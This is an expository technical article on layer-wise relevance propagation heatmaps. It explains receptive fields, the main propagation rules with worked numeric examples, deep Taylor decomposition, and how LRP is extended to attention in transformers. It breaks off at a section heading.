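# Layer-wise relevance propagation: heatmaps of image classifiers and the effect of receptive-field size

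## Image classifiers, heatmaps and receptive fields

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output of an image classifier back to the pixels of the image. An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and computes a numerical score for each class it can recognise, such as "cat" or "scooter". LRP divides one of those scores among the pixels. Each pixel's share, called its relevance, is positive if the pixel counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it. Colouring every pixel by its relevance gives a heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* for two families of classifier, neural networks and the older bag-of-words models. They objected that both give a classification without showing where in the picture the evidence lay, which someone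 checking the result, in medical imaging for instance, also needs to know.

Some heatmaps trace fine outlines, while others show only broad blobs. Much of the difference comes from the size of the image regions the classifier works with internally, which dep
ends on how it computes a score from pixels.

### From pixels to a score

A convolutional network computes its scores in layers of units, each of which produces one number, its activation. A unit in a convolutional layer takes a small square of activations from the layer below (or of pixels, in the first layer), often 3 by 3, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. The layer applies the same square of weights, the kernel, at every position, so its outputs form a grid, or feature map, of how well one small pattern matches at each place. A layer has many kernels and therefore many feature maps. The network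 in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which was trained on 1.2 million photographs, has between 64 and 256 per layer. After training, the weights stay the same for every image and only the activations change.

Two operations come between the convolutions. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Pooling shrinks the grid by replacing each small block of activations with its largest value (max-pooling) or its mean (average pooling). The last layers combine the remaining activations into one score $S_c$ for each class $c$.

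Most networks then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}$. Heatmap methods usually start from the score $S_c$ instead. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so a heatmap of the probability of "cat" would partly show why the picture is not a dog. Simonyan and colleagues encountered the same problem when they searched for artificial images that a network would rate as highly as possible for a given class, and maximising the probability gave visually poor results.

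Bag-of-words classifiers start from local features. A local feature is a list of numbers that describes one small window of the image, for example its shapes, colours or texture; SIFT descriptors, which record the directions of edges, are a common choice. The program computes local features for many windows across the picture. During training it also groups the local features of many images, often by k-means clustering, and keeps the centre of each group as a "visual word". For a new image it measures how strongly each local feature $l_j$ matches visual word $d$, a quantity $m_d(l_j)$, and pools the matches over all $M$ windows. Bach and colleagues cover the usual kinds of pooling with one formula:

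$$x_d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} m_d(l_j)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the average, which is sum-pooling up to a constant factor, and as $p$ grows without limit it becomes the maximum. The image is now a single vector $x$ with one entry per visual word. A support vector machine compares it with the vectors $x_i$ of selected training images:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

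Here $k$ measures similarity, $y_i$ is the label of the training image, and $\alpha_i$ and $b$ are learned in training. A positive $f(x)$ means that the class is present. In the basic version, the pooled vector contains no positions, so tracing the score back to the pixels requires a record of which window each local feature came from.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A coloured pixel in a heatmap can mean either that changing the pixel would change the score (sensitivity) or that the pixel supplies part of the current score (contribution). Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the difference with a classifier that computes a weighted sum of pixel values, $f(x) = \sum_p x_p w_p$. The contribution of pixel $p$ is $x_p w_p$, and the contributions add up to the score. Its sensitivity is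 $|w_p|$, or $w_p^2$ in some variants, and does not depend on the pixel's value. Suppose one pixel has value 0 and weight 5, and another has value 4 and weight 1. The second pixel contributes the entire score of 4, but its squared sensitivity is only 1, compared with 25 for the first pixel.

The same thing happens in photographs. For a picture of a scooter, Samek and colleagues found high sensitivity on stretches of empty street. This is not a malfunction, since painting something like a motorbike onto the road there really would raise the scooter score. But the bare road is no part of why the score is high now, and the LRP map of the same picture stays on scooter-like structures. (One picture illustrates the distinction; it is not much evidence about which kind of map is more reliable.)

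Bach and colleagues give a more general reason for not using the gradient to measure contributions. In a non-linear classifier, the slope of the score at an image has no direct relation to the score's value there. They want to explain the score relative to zero, where it favours neither presence nor absence. The gradient need not point towards the nearest image with a score of zero, and may instead lead to a local peak where the classification is unchanged.

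A pixel's contribution to the score is not uniquely defined, as a derivative is. The score of a deep network, unlike a weighted sum of pixel values, does not split into one term per pixel, so someone has to choose how to divide it. The propagation rules of LRP are ways of dividing it.

Two other kinds of heatmap often appear beside LRP. One is the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which shows only how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the score with respect to each colour channel of each pixel, and the map shows the largest absolute value among a pixel's channels. These values have no sign and do not add up to the score.

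Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, sums the maps weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. The result has the same resolution as that layer, perhaps 7 by 7, so it is coarse when enlarged to the size of the image. Because Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, it measures something between sensitivity and contribution.

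### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence its activation. In a first layer with 3×3 kernels, each unit has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels. A unit in a second such layer combines the outputs of nine first-layer units whose fields overlap, so its own receptive field is 5×5 pixels.

The general rule needs two quantities for each layer $l$: the width $r_l$ of a unit's field, and the distance $j_l$ between neighbouring units, both in input pixels. Let $k_l$ be the kernel size and $s_l$ the stride, the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. At the input, $r_0 = j_0 = 1$, and then

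$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

A unit spans $k_l$ units of the layer below. The first of them covers $r_{l-1}$ pixels, and each of the others lies $j_{l-1}$ pixels further along. For three 3×3 convolutions, a 2×2 pooling and one more 3×3 convolution the rule gives:

| Layer | Kernel $k$ | Stride $s$ | Distance $j$ | Field $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
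| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The pooling layer itself widens the receptive field by only one pixel. Its main effect is on the next layer, because it leaves neighbouring units two pixels apart. The last convolution therefore widens the field by four pixels, while each earlier one widened it by two. ReLU acts on each activation separately, so it doesn't change the field's size.

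Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solved the recurrence in closed form, $r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$, which gives $1+2+2+2+1+4 = 12$ for the case in the table. They also computed the width of the final units' fields in well-known image classifiers: 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. ResNets have several routes from input to output, and their figures are for the route with the largest field. These networks commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a final unit of ResNet-50 can in principle depend on every pixel. The field of a unit near the edge extends well past the border into the padding, the artificial values that the network places around the image.

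### Why the effective field is smaller

Every pixel in a receptive field can in principle affect the unit, but a pixel in the middle has many more routes to it through the intermediate layers than a pixel at the edge. In the small network in the table, if we count connections along one row of the 12-pixel field, the six pixels from the edge to the middle have 1, 4, 10, 17, 23 and 26 routes to the final unit. The counts repeat in reverse on the other side. The middle six pixels have 132 of the 162 routes. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so each corner pixel has 1 route and each of the four central pixels has 676.

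*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls the part of the receptive field whose influence is not negligible the effective receptive field, and derives its shape. For a stack of $n$ convolutions with stride 1, equally weighted kernels of width $k$, and no ReLU, the influence of the pixels approaches a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$ as $n$ grows. The full field grows in proportion to $n$, but the bell curve widens only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With 3×3 kernels, going from 20 to 80 layers widens the full field from 41 to 161 pixels, while the standard deviation increases from about 3.7 to about 7.3 pixels.

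Real networks violate some of the proof's assumptions, which are that every layer has the same weights and, in the extension to ReLU, that the gradients are independent of the weights. The prediction was still fairly accurate when Luo and colleagues tested it in artificial networks, where the effective field's size grew as depth to the power 0.56 instead of the predicted 0.5. They also found that pooling and other subsampling enlarge the effective field, while skip connections, which carry activations past some layers of a ResNet, shrink it.

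Training also enlarges the effective receptive field, but not to the size of the full receptive field. In a ResNet that labels every pixel of a street scene, the top units had a receptive field 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels wide with random weights and nearly 150 after training, which is still less than a tenth of the full field's area. In the same study, a classifier trained on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels had a receptive field 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the picture, but its effective field did not quite fill the picture even after training.

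More recent measurements agree on the direction. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that effective fields in ResNet-50, averaged over 5,000 photographs, widened by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage of the network to the next, close to the factor of 2 by which each stage coarsens its grid. Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*, studied a network that predicts how the grains in a metal grow. Its receptive field was 35 pixels wide and its effective field 12.3 pixels across, or 9.7% of the area. When they deepened the network, the effective field stopped growing at a size that depended on how far ahead the network had to predict. The effective field therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture. It is unclear how far these numbers apply to classifiers,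 since grain growth is a very local process and recognising an object usually takes more context.

All these figures come from gradients, so they measure sensitivity, and a map of contributions may spread somewhat differently over the field. They also depend on the cut-off for "negligible". Luo and colleagues counted pixels above roughly 5% of the central value in their experiments on depth, while the ResNet-50 figures use one standard deviation of a fitted bell curve. Ratios within one study are therefore safer to quote than comparisons of pixel counts between studies. The receptive field calculated from the recurrence needs no cut-off, but it is only an upper bound. *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* (2026), which deals with one-dimensional spectra, says the effective field may be substantially smaller even for three layers of kernel size 3, which have a receptive field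 of 7.

### Four sizes that are easy to confuse

Work on heatmaps involves four different sizes, all in pixels, and authors may call any of them a "window", a "patch" or a "region".

A unit's receptive field depends on the kernel sizes and strides of the layers between the input and that unit, so changing it requires a change to the architecture. It differs from layer to layer, and "the receptive field of VGG-16" normally refers to that of the last convolutional or pooling layer. The class score, however, depends on the whole input.

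In a bag-of-words classifier, the window of a local feature serves as its receptive field, because pixels outside the window don't affect the feature. The designer chooses the window directly rather than enlarging it by stacking layers.

The input window is the crop, tile, patch or video snippet that the classifier receives at once. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, made ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, computed a gradient map for each and averaged the ten maps. Pixels outside a crop cannot appear in its map, however large the receptive field is.

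The input window can also be smaller than the receptive field. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) applied the recurrence to a network for game-playing agents and calculated a receptive field 141 pixels wide, about 220% of the width of its 64-pixel input. When they rendered the same scene at 112 pixels, the field was still 141 pixels wide, but this was now about 125% of the input width. Here the larger input showed the same scene in finer detail. A larger input gives a classifier new context only when it is a wider crop that takes in more of the surroundings at the same scale.

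The last size is that of the block of pixels an experimenter alters to test a heatmap. In a test described by Samek and colleagues, the experimenter disturbs the regions with the highest relevance and records how much the classifier's score drops. The experimenter can choose the block size freely, but the effect of a given block depends on the classifier. A block 10 pixels wide covers a tiny part of a 483-pixel receptive field, but it can erase a local feature whose window is no bigger than the block.

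## How the score is passed back to the pixels

Bach and colleagues defined LRP in 2015 as a set of constraints and left open how to satisfy them, so many different procedures can produce a heatmap labelled "LRP". Reading a map properly requires knowing which propagation rule produced it, often layer by layer.

### The constraints

The main constraint is conservation. Let $R_i^{(l)}$ be the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, where layer 1 holds the pixels. The total has to equal the score $f(x)$ in every layer:

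$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Requiring the relevances to add up to the score is not enough, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. In it, a classifier adds up one term per input, and each input receives a share of the score in proportion to the absolute size of its term. If the terms are 3 and −1, the score is 2 and the shares are 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to the score, but the second input gets positive relevance even though it counts against the class. The sensible division gives each input its own term, 3 and −1.

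They therefore also require relevance to travel along the connections of the network. The message $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to its input $i$, and the messages must satisfy two equations:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

A unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above, and the messages it sends to the layer below add up to the same amount. Total relevance is therefore conserved from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues mention another constraint that can narrow the choice of messages. When a unit's relevance and total input are both positive, an input that contributes more should not receive a smaller message.

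None of this fixes the size of the messages.

### The basic rule

Write $x_i$ for the activation of a unit in the lower layer (or the value of a pixel), $w_{ij}$ for the weight that connects it to unit $j$ above, and $b_j$ for the constant that unit $j$ adds, its bias. On the way up, the network computes

$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j)$$

where $g$ is the activation function, usually ReLU. Each $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributed to unit $j$, so the obvious way to divide $R_j$ is in proportion to these contributions. Adding up the messages that reach input $i$ gives the basic rule:

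$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

The activation function $g$ does not appear because it has one input and one output, so all of the relevance passes straight through it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists this step as the identity rule. LRP, unlike methods based on derivatives, therefore does not need $g$ to be smooth.

A small example network has three inputs with values (1, 2, 1), two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The first hidden unit has weights (1, 1, 0) and the second has (0, 1, −1), so their activations are $1+2+0=3$ and $0+2-1=1$. The output weights are (1, 2), so the score is $3+2=5$.

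The backward pass splits the score of 5 into 3 for the first hidden unit and 2 for the second. The first unit's inputs contributed 1, 2 and 0 to its total of 3, so its relevance of 3 divides into (1, 2, 0). The second unit's inputs contributed 0, 2 and −1 to its total of 1, so its relevance of 2 divides into (0, 4, −2). Adding these gives the three inputs relevances of (1, 6, −2), which sum to the score of 5.

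The second input's relevance of 6 is larger than the entire score. This is possible because conservation requires only that the relevances sum to the score, and the third input's −2 offsets part of the 6. The third input's relevance is negative because it lowered the activation of a unit that raised the score.

### Biases and the epsilon rule

If a unit has a bias, the messages to its inputs add up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, and the bias absorbs the rest. Suppose the second hidden unit had a bias of 1. Its activation would be 2, the score would be 7, and the unit's relevance would be 4. The inputs would still get (1, 6, −2), and the remaining 2 would stay with the bias. A negative bias injects relevance instead. With a bias of −0.5, the score falls to 4, but the inputs still get a total of 5. When units have biases, the pixel relevances therefore add up to the score only if the biases are counted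 as extra inputs.

The basic rule also has a numerical problem. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the ratios become huge. With contributions of 100 and −99.9, a unit whose relevance is 1 would send messages of 1,000 and −999. A map made of such messages consists largely of noise. The epsilon rule adds a stabiliser to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

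$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

In the example, setting $\varepsilon = 1$ in the lower layer gives the inputs relevance scores of (0.75, 3.5, −1). The signs are unchanged, but the sum is now 3.25 because the stabiliser has absorbed 1.75. It absorbed a quarter of the first hidden unit's relevance and half of the second's, because the second unit's activation was smaller. The rule thus reduces noise by damping units whose inputs have a small sum. A very large $\varepsilon$ would absorb nearly all the relevance. The effect of $\varepsilon$ depends on the typical size of the activations, so the same value can be negligible in one layer but drastic in another.

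### Rules that separate positive and negative contributions

Bach and colleagues proposed a second way to keep the messages bounded. Let $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ be the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and let $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ be their sums over all inputs of unit $j$, including the bias. The rule divides the relevance separately within each group:

$$R_i = \sum_j \Big(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\Big) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

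Later papers usually put a minus sign before $\beta$ and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$. An early example, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), uses the factors $1+\beta$ and $-\beta$. The setting now known as $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ would be $\alpha=2$, $\beta=-1$ in the 2015 notation. The values below follow the later convention.

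With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ the rule ignores negative contributions. In the example, the first hidden unit still passes on (1, 2, 0), but the second now passes on (0, 2, 0), because only its second input contributes positively. The total is (1, 4, 0), which adds up to 5 and has no large terms that offset each other, so the map is smooth. But the third input gets no relevance, although the score would rise to 7 without it. If the starting score is positive, this rule cannot show evidence against the class.

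With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, negative contributions count again and the inputs get (2, 8, −2). These add up to 8, although the hidden units' relevances add up to only 5. The second hidden unit conserves its relevance of 2, because it sends out 4 and −2. The first has a relevance of 3 but sends out 6, because it has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive ones. The condition $\alpha-\beta=1$ guarantees conservation only in units that have contributions of both signs. For exact conservation, an implementation would have to use $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ in the other units.

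The gamma rule, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues introduced in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview* (2019), keeps the negative contributions but gives extra weight to the positive ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is the positive part of a weight. At $\gamma=0$ this is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$. In the example, $\gamma=1$ gives about (1, 4.67, −0.67), which lies between the two. The rule also limits how much relevance can be amplified. In an active unit without a bias, no input's share can exceed $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ times the unit's relevance, which is a factor of 5 for $\gamma=0.25$. With the basic rule there is no limit. (This form assumes that activations are not negative. For networks where they can be, there is a version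 that boosts whichever sign the unit's own total has.)

Pixels need a separate rule because the value zero has no special meaning for them. All the rules so far multiply by $x_i$, so a pixel with the value 0 gets no relevance, even if the classifier recognises the object by its blackness. Many networks also shift the pixel values before the first layer so that zero stands for an average colour. The first-layer rule, written $z^{\mathcal B}$ and often read "z-beta", uses the lowest and highest values $l_i$ and $h_i$ that a pixel can take:

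$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k \big(x_k w_{kj} - l_k w_{kj}^+ - h_k w_{kj}^-\big)}\, R_j$$

If the inputs in the example can range from 0 to 2, this rule gives relevances of about (1, 3.33, 0.67). The third input's relevance, which was negative under the basic rule, is now positive. This input suppresses the second hidden unit, but at its maximum of 2 it would have switched the unit off. Compared with that, its value of 1 counts in favour of the class. The numerator can't be negative, so this rule never reverses the sign of the relevance arriving from above.

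The table collects the results. In every row the hidden units start with relevances of 3 and 2.

| Rule for the lower layer | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 6 | −2 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.75 | 3.5 | −1 | 3.25 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 2 | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 1 | 4.67 | −0.67 | 5 |
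| First-layer, range 0 to 2 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 5 |

All six rows are explanations of the same score from the same network. The second input matters most in every row, but even the sign of the third input's relevance varies between rows.

### The basic rule and the gradient

In a ReLU network the basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. In the example, the gradient of the score is $1\cdot(1,1,0) + 2\cdot(0,1,-1) = (1, 3, -2)$. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding input value gives (1, 6, −2), the first row of the table.

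The general proof goes down one layer at a time. Suppose that $R_j = x_j\,\partial f/\partial x_j$ holds for every unit in some layer. It holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself. An active ReLU unit without a bias has $x_j = z_j$, so $R_j/z_j = \partial f/\partial x_j$. Substituting this into the basic rule gives

$$R_i = \sum_j x_i w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

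Inactive units have no relevance and pass on no gradient, so they don't affect the argument. The equality also holds with biases if $z_j$ includes them, as in the basic rule above, but the pixel relevances then no longer add up to the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists this equivalence among the known cases where two differently motivated methods coincide.

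The simplest form of LRP differs from a gradient map only in that it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value and keeps the sign. It therefore also inherits the weaknesses of gradients. In deep networks, gradients change erratically between similar inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the noise in gradient-times-input maps to this effect. The other propagation rules are largely attempts to remove that noise.

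The link between relevance and gradients also makes LRP easier to implement. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, computes relevance as the input times a modified gradient. The software runs one ordinary backward pass and changes the local derivative only at certain layers.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far rest on plausibility. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed in *Explaining Nonlinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2017), is an attempt to derive them. The starting point is the ordinary first-order Taylor expansion. If $\tilde x$ is an image for which the score is zero, a root point, then

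$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of one pixel.

Bach and colleagues had already considered this for the entire classifier and saw two difficulties. The nearest root may be an image that looks identical to the original, so the difference between the two explains nothing. Searching instead along a straight line to a photograph of another class produces blends of the two pictures, which don't look like natural images.

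Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one unit at a time. Treat a unit's relevance as its activation times a constant, $R_j = c_j x_j$. While a ReLU unit is active, its activation is a linear function of its inputs, so a root is easy to find: choose a direction $v$ and move from $x$ to $\tilde x = x - tv$, with $t$ just large enough for the activation to reach zero. That happens at $t = z_j / \sum_k v_k w_{kj}$. The Taylor term for input $i$ is $c_j w_{ij}\, t\, v_i$, and inserting $t$ gives

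$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k v_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The direction determines the rule. Shrinking all inputs towards zero ($v = x$) gives the basic rule, with the bias left out of the denominator. Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights gives the rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, and shrinking those inputs faster than the rest gives the gamma rule. Moving each pixel towards whichever end of its range would lower the activation gives the first-layer rule. Stopping slightly short of the root gives the epsilon rule, and the activation remaining there corresponds to what $\varepsilon$ absorbs.

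For the second hidden unit in the example, the basic rule compares the input (1, 2, 1) with the root (0, 0, 0). The rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ compares it with (1, 1, 1), which differs only in the second input, so that input gets all the relevance. The first-layer rule uses a root where the second and third inputs are both 4/3. Each rule correctly identifies what distinguishes the actual input from a reference input, but the rules use different references.

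This is a useful way to read the rules, but calling it a "derivation" overstates its support for them. The direction $v$ can be chosen freely, and every direction in which the activation falls to zero yields a rule that conserves relevance. The factor $c_j$ is not really constant either, since it depends on the same inputs through other units. Critics have also objected that root points often do not exist where the theory requires them.

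### Different rules at different depths

Since no rule is best on every count, practitioners usually combine several in one network. Montavon, Binder and colleagues describe such a combination in their overview of 2019 for VGG-16, a classifier with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The accompanying tutorial code uses these settings:

| Layers of VGG-16 | Rule | Setting |
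|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Basic | tiny stabiliser only |
| Convolutions 8 to 13 | Epsilon | 0.25 times the root mean square of $z_j$ in the layer |
| Convolutions 2 to 7 | Gamma | $\gamma = 0.25$ |
| Convolution 1 | First-layer | range from black to white |

The choice of rule depends on what each layer does. Units near the output mix evidence for many classes, so the basic rule is used there because it stays close to the function the network computes. In the middle layers, the same kernels apply at hundreds of positions and produce many small, contradictory contributions, which the epsilon rule filters out. In the lower layers, the gamma rule is used more for readability than for accuracy. It spreads relevance over whole features instead of scattered single pixels, so a person can recognise what the map shows.

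The choice of rule matters a great deal, but the best rule differed between experiments. Binder and colleagues replaced the pixels with the highest relevance with random colours and recorded how fast the score fell. On the photograph collections ImageNet and MIT Places, the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=1$ found the influential pixels best. The rule with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ did worse, and $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ came last. Both gave smooth heatmaps, so a smooth heatmap isn't necessarily a faithful one. In vision transformers, however, Achtibat and colleagues obtained much better results with the gamma rule than with the epsilon rule. The studies used different networks and different ways of removing pixels, so neither result establishes which rule is best in general.

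### Pooling, visual words and local renormalisation

Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the rules apply to it unchanged. The rule for max-pooling gives all the relevance to the unit with the largest activation in the block. Bach and colleagues obtain this rule as the limiting case of the pooling formula with exponent $p$ that they use for bag-of-words classifiers.

In those classifiers relevance takes three steps to reach the pixels. First, the score splits among the visual words. If the similarity measure $k$ is a sum of separate terms $k_d$, one for each of the $V$ visual words, this split is exact:

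$$R_d = \frac{b}{V} + \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, k_d(x_{i,d}, x_d)$$

Here $x_{i,d}$ is entry $d$ of the selected training image $x_i$. For other similarity measures Bach and colleagues use a Taylor expansion around a root, so the split is only approximate. In the second step, the relevance of each visual word goes to the local features that matched it:

$$R_{l_j} = \sum_d R_d\,\frac{m_d(l_j)^p}{\sum_{j'} m_d(l_{j'})^p}$$

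This is the basic rule with the matches in place of the contributions $z_{ij}$. A visual word that matched nothing in the image can still have relevance, because its absence may be informative. That relevance goes equally to all local features. The last step spreads each local feature's relevance evenly over the pixels of its window.

Local renormalisation was common in convolutional networks of the early 2010s. It divides an activation by a quantity that grows with the activations around it:

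$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\big(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^c}$$

Treating the divisor as a constant sends all the relevance to $x_k$ and none to the neighbours that suppressed it. Binder and colleagues instead used a Taylor expansion, which gives each neighbour $j$ a term proportional to $-x_k x_j^2$, so its relevance can be negative. In their pixel test, this clearly improved the maps made with $\varepsilon=0.01$ or $\varepsilon=1$. With the alpha-beta rule, it helped a little on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and made almost no difference on the two large collections.

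### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Transformers raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers mix information between tokens. Three sets of learned weights turn the tokens into the matrices $Q$ (queries), $K$ (keys) and $V$ (values), and the layer computes

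$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Row $j$ of $A$ holds the attention weights, which determine how much of each token's value goes into output $j$. Unlike the weights of a convolution, they change with every image. The output is therefore a product of two activations, and applying the basic rule to both factors would hand out the relevance twice.

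The simplest solution is to treat the attention weights as fixed and pass relevance only through $V$. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) takes this approach, and identifies attention and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable maps in transformers. The method, known as CP-LRP, conserves relevance, but it cannot explain why the network attended to one patch rather than another, because no relevance reaches the queries and keys.

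Achtibat and colleagues wanted to attribute those as well. Their method, AttnLRP, gives each factor of a product an equal share. For an attention weight $A_{ji}$ this means

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}}$$

and the formula for $V_{ip}$ is the same except that the sum runs over $j$. The factor 2 makes the two halves add up to the original relevance. An equal split is reasonable in so far as a product becomes zero whichever factor one removes.

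For the softmax they expand the function at the actual input. If $x_i$ are the values that enter the softmax, $s_i$ its outputs and $R_{s_i}$ the relevances of those outputs, the rule is

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance. For example, inputs of 1.1 and 0 have a softmax of about 0.75 and 0.25. If only the first output has relevance, equal to 1, the first input gets $1.1\times(1-0.75)\approx 0.27$ and the second gets 0. The other 0.73 goes to an implicit bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that each output of a softmax with $N$ inputs is $1/N$ even when all the inputs are zero, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs. Forcing the missing relevance onto the inputs can also make the results blow up, because an input of zero may then receive relevance, and the next step down divides by that zero.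 In one language-model example, two older rules of this kind produced relevances of up to $10^{15}$, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result almost unchanged, so a Taylor expansion at the actual input attributes nearly everything to the bias and almost nothing to the inputs. Both transformer methods therefore treat the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged. Binder and colleagues had found this option inferior for local renormalisation. Achtibat and colleagues show that it can also be derived from a Taylor expansion around zero, and argue from their test results that the simplification is harmless.

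Those tests removed patches or words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better. For the vision transformer ViT-B-16 on ImageNet, gradient times input reached 0.80 and CP-LRP with the epsilon rule reached 2.53. With the gamma rule, CP-LRP reached 6.06 and AttnLRP reached 6.19. For images, nearly all of the improvement came from reducing the old problem of noise in the linear layers, and very little came from the new attention rules. The attention rules made a larger difference in language models, where the tests used the epsilon rule throughout. For LLaMa 2 classifying film reviews, AttnLRP reached 2.50 and CP-LRP reached 1.72.

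*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the attention rules themselves, pointing out that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. Take the product $2\times3\times4 = 24$. A network that first multiplies 2 by 3 gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that first multiplies 3 by 4 gives them 12, 6 and 6. Yet the two networks compute the same function, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in both. In a small attention network without softmax that classified handwritten digits, the relevances from two equivalent orders of multiplication had a correlation of only 0.79.

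You and colleagues also compared relevance with the effect of removing one word at a time from a sentence. For the language model BERT on the SST collection of film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, so not sending relevance through the softmax helped. On longer reviews the two were nearly equal (0.26 and 0.25), and when words were removed cumulatively from the SST sentences, AttnLRP did slightly better. These results cover only text and one model, but together with the small gap in the ViT-B-16 results they suggest that sending relevance through the softmax is often not worth the effort.

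### Relevance of position

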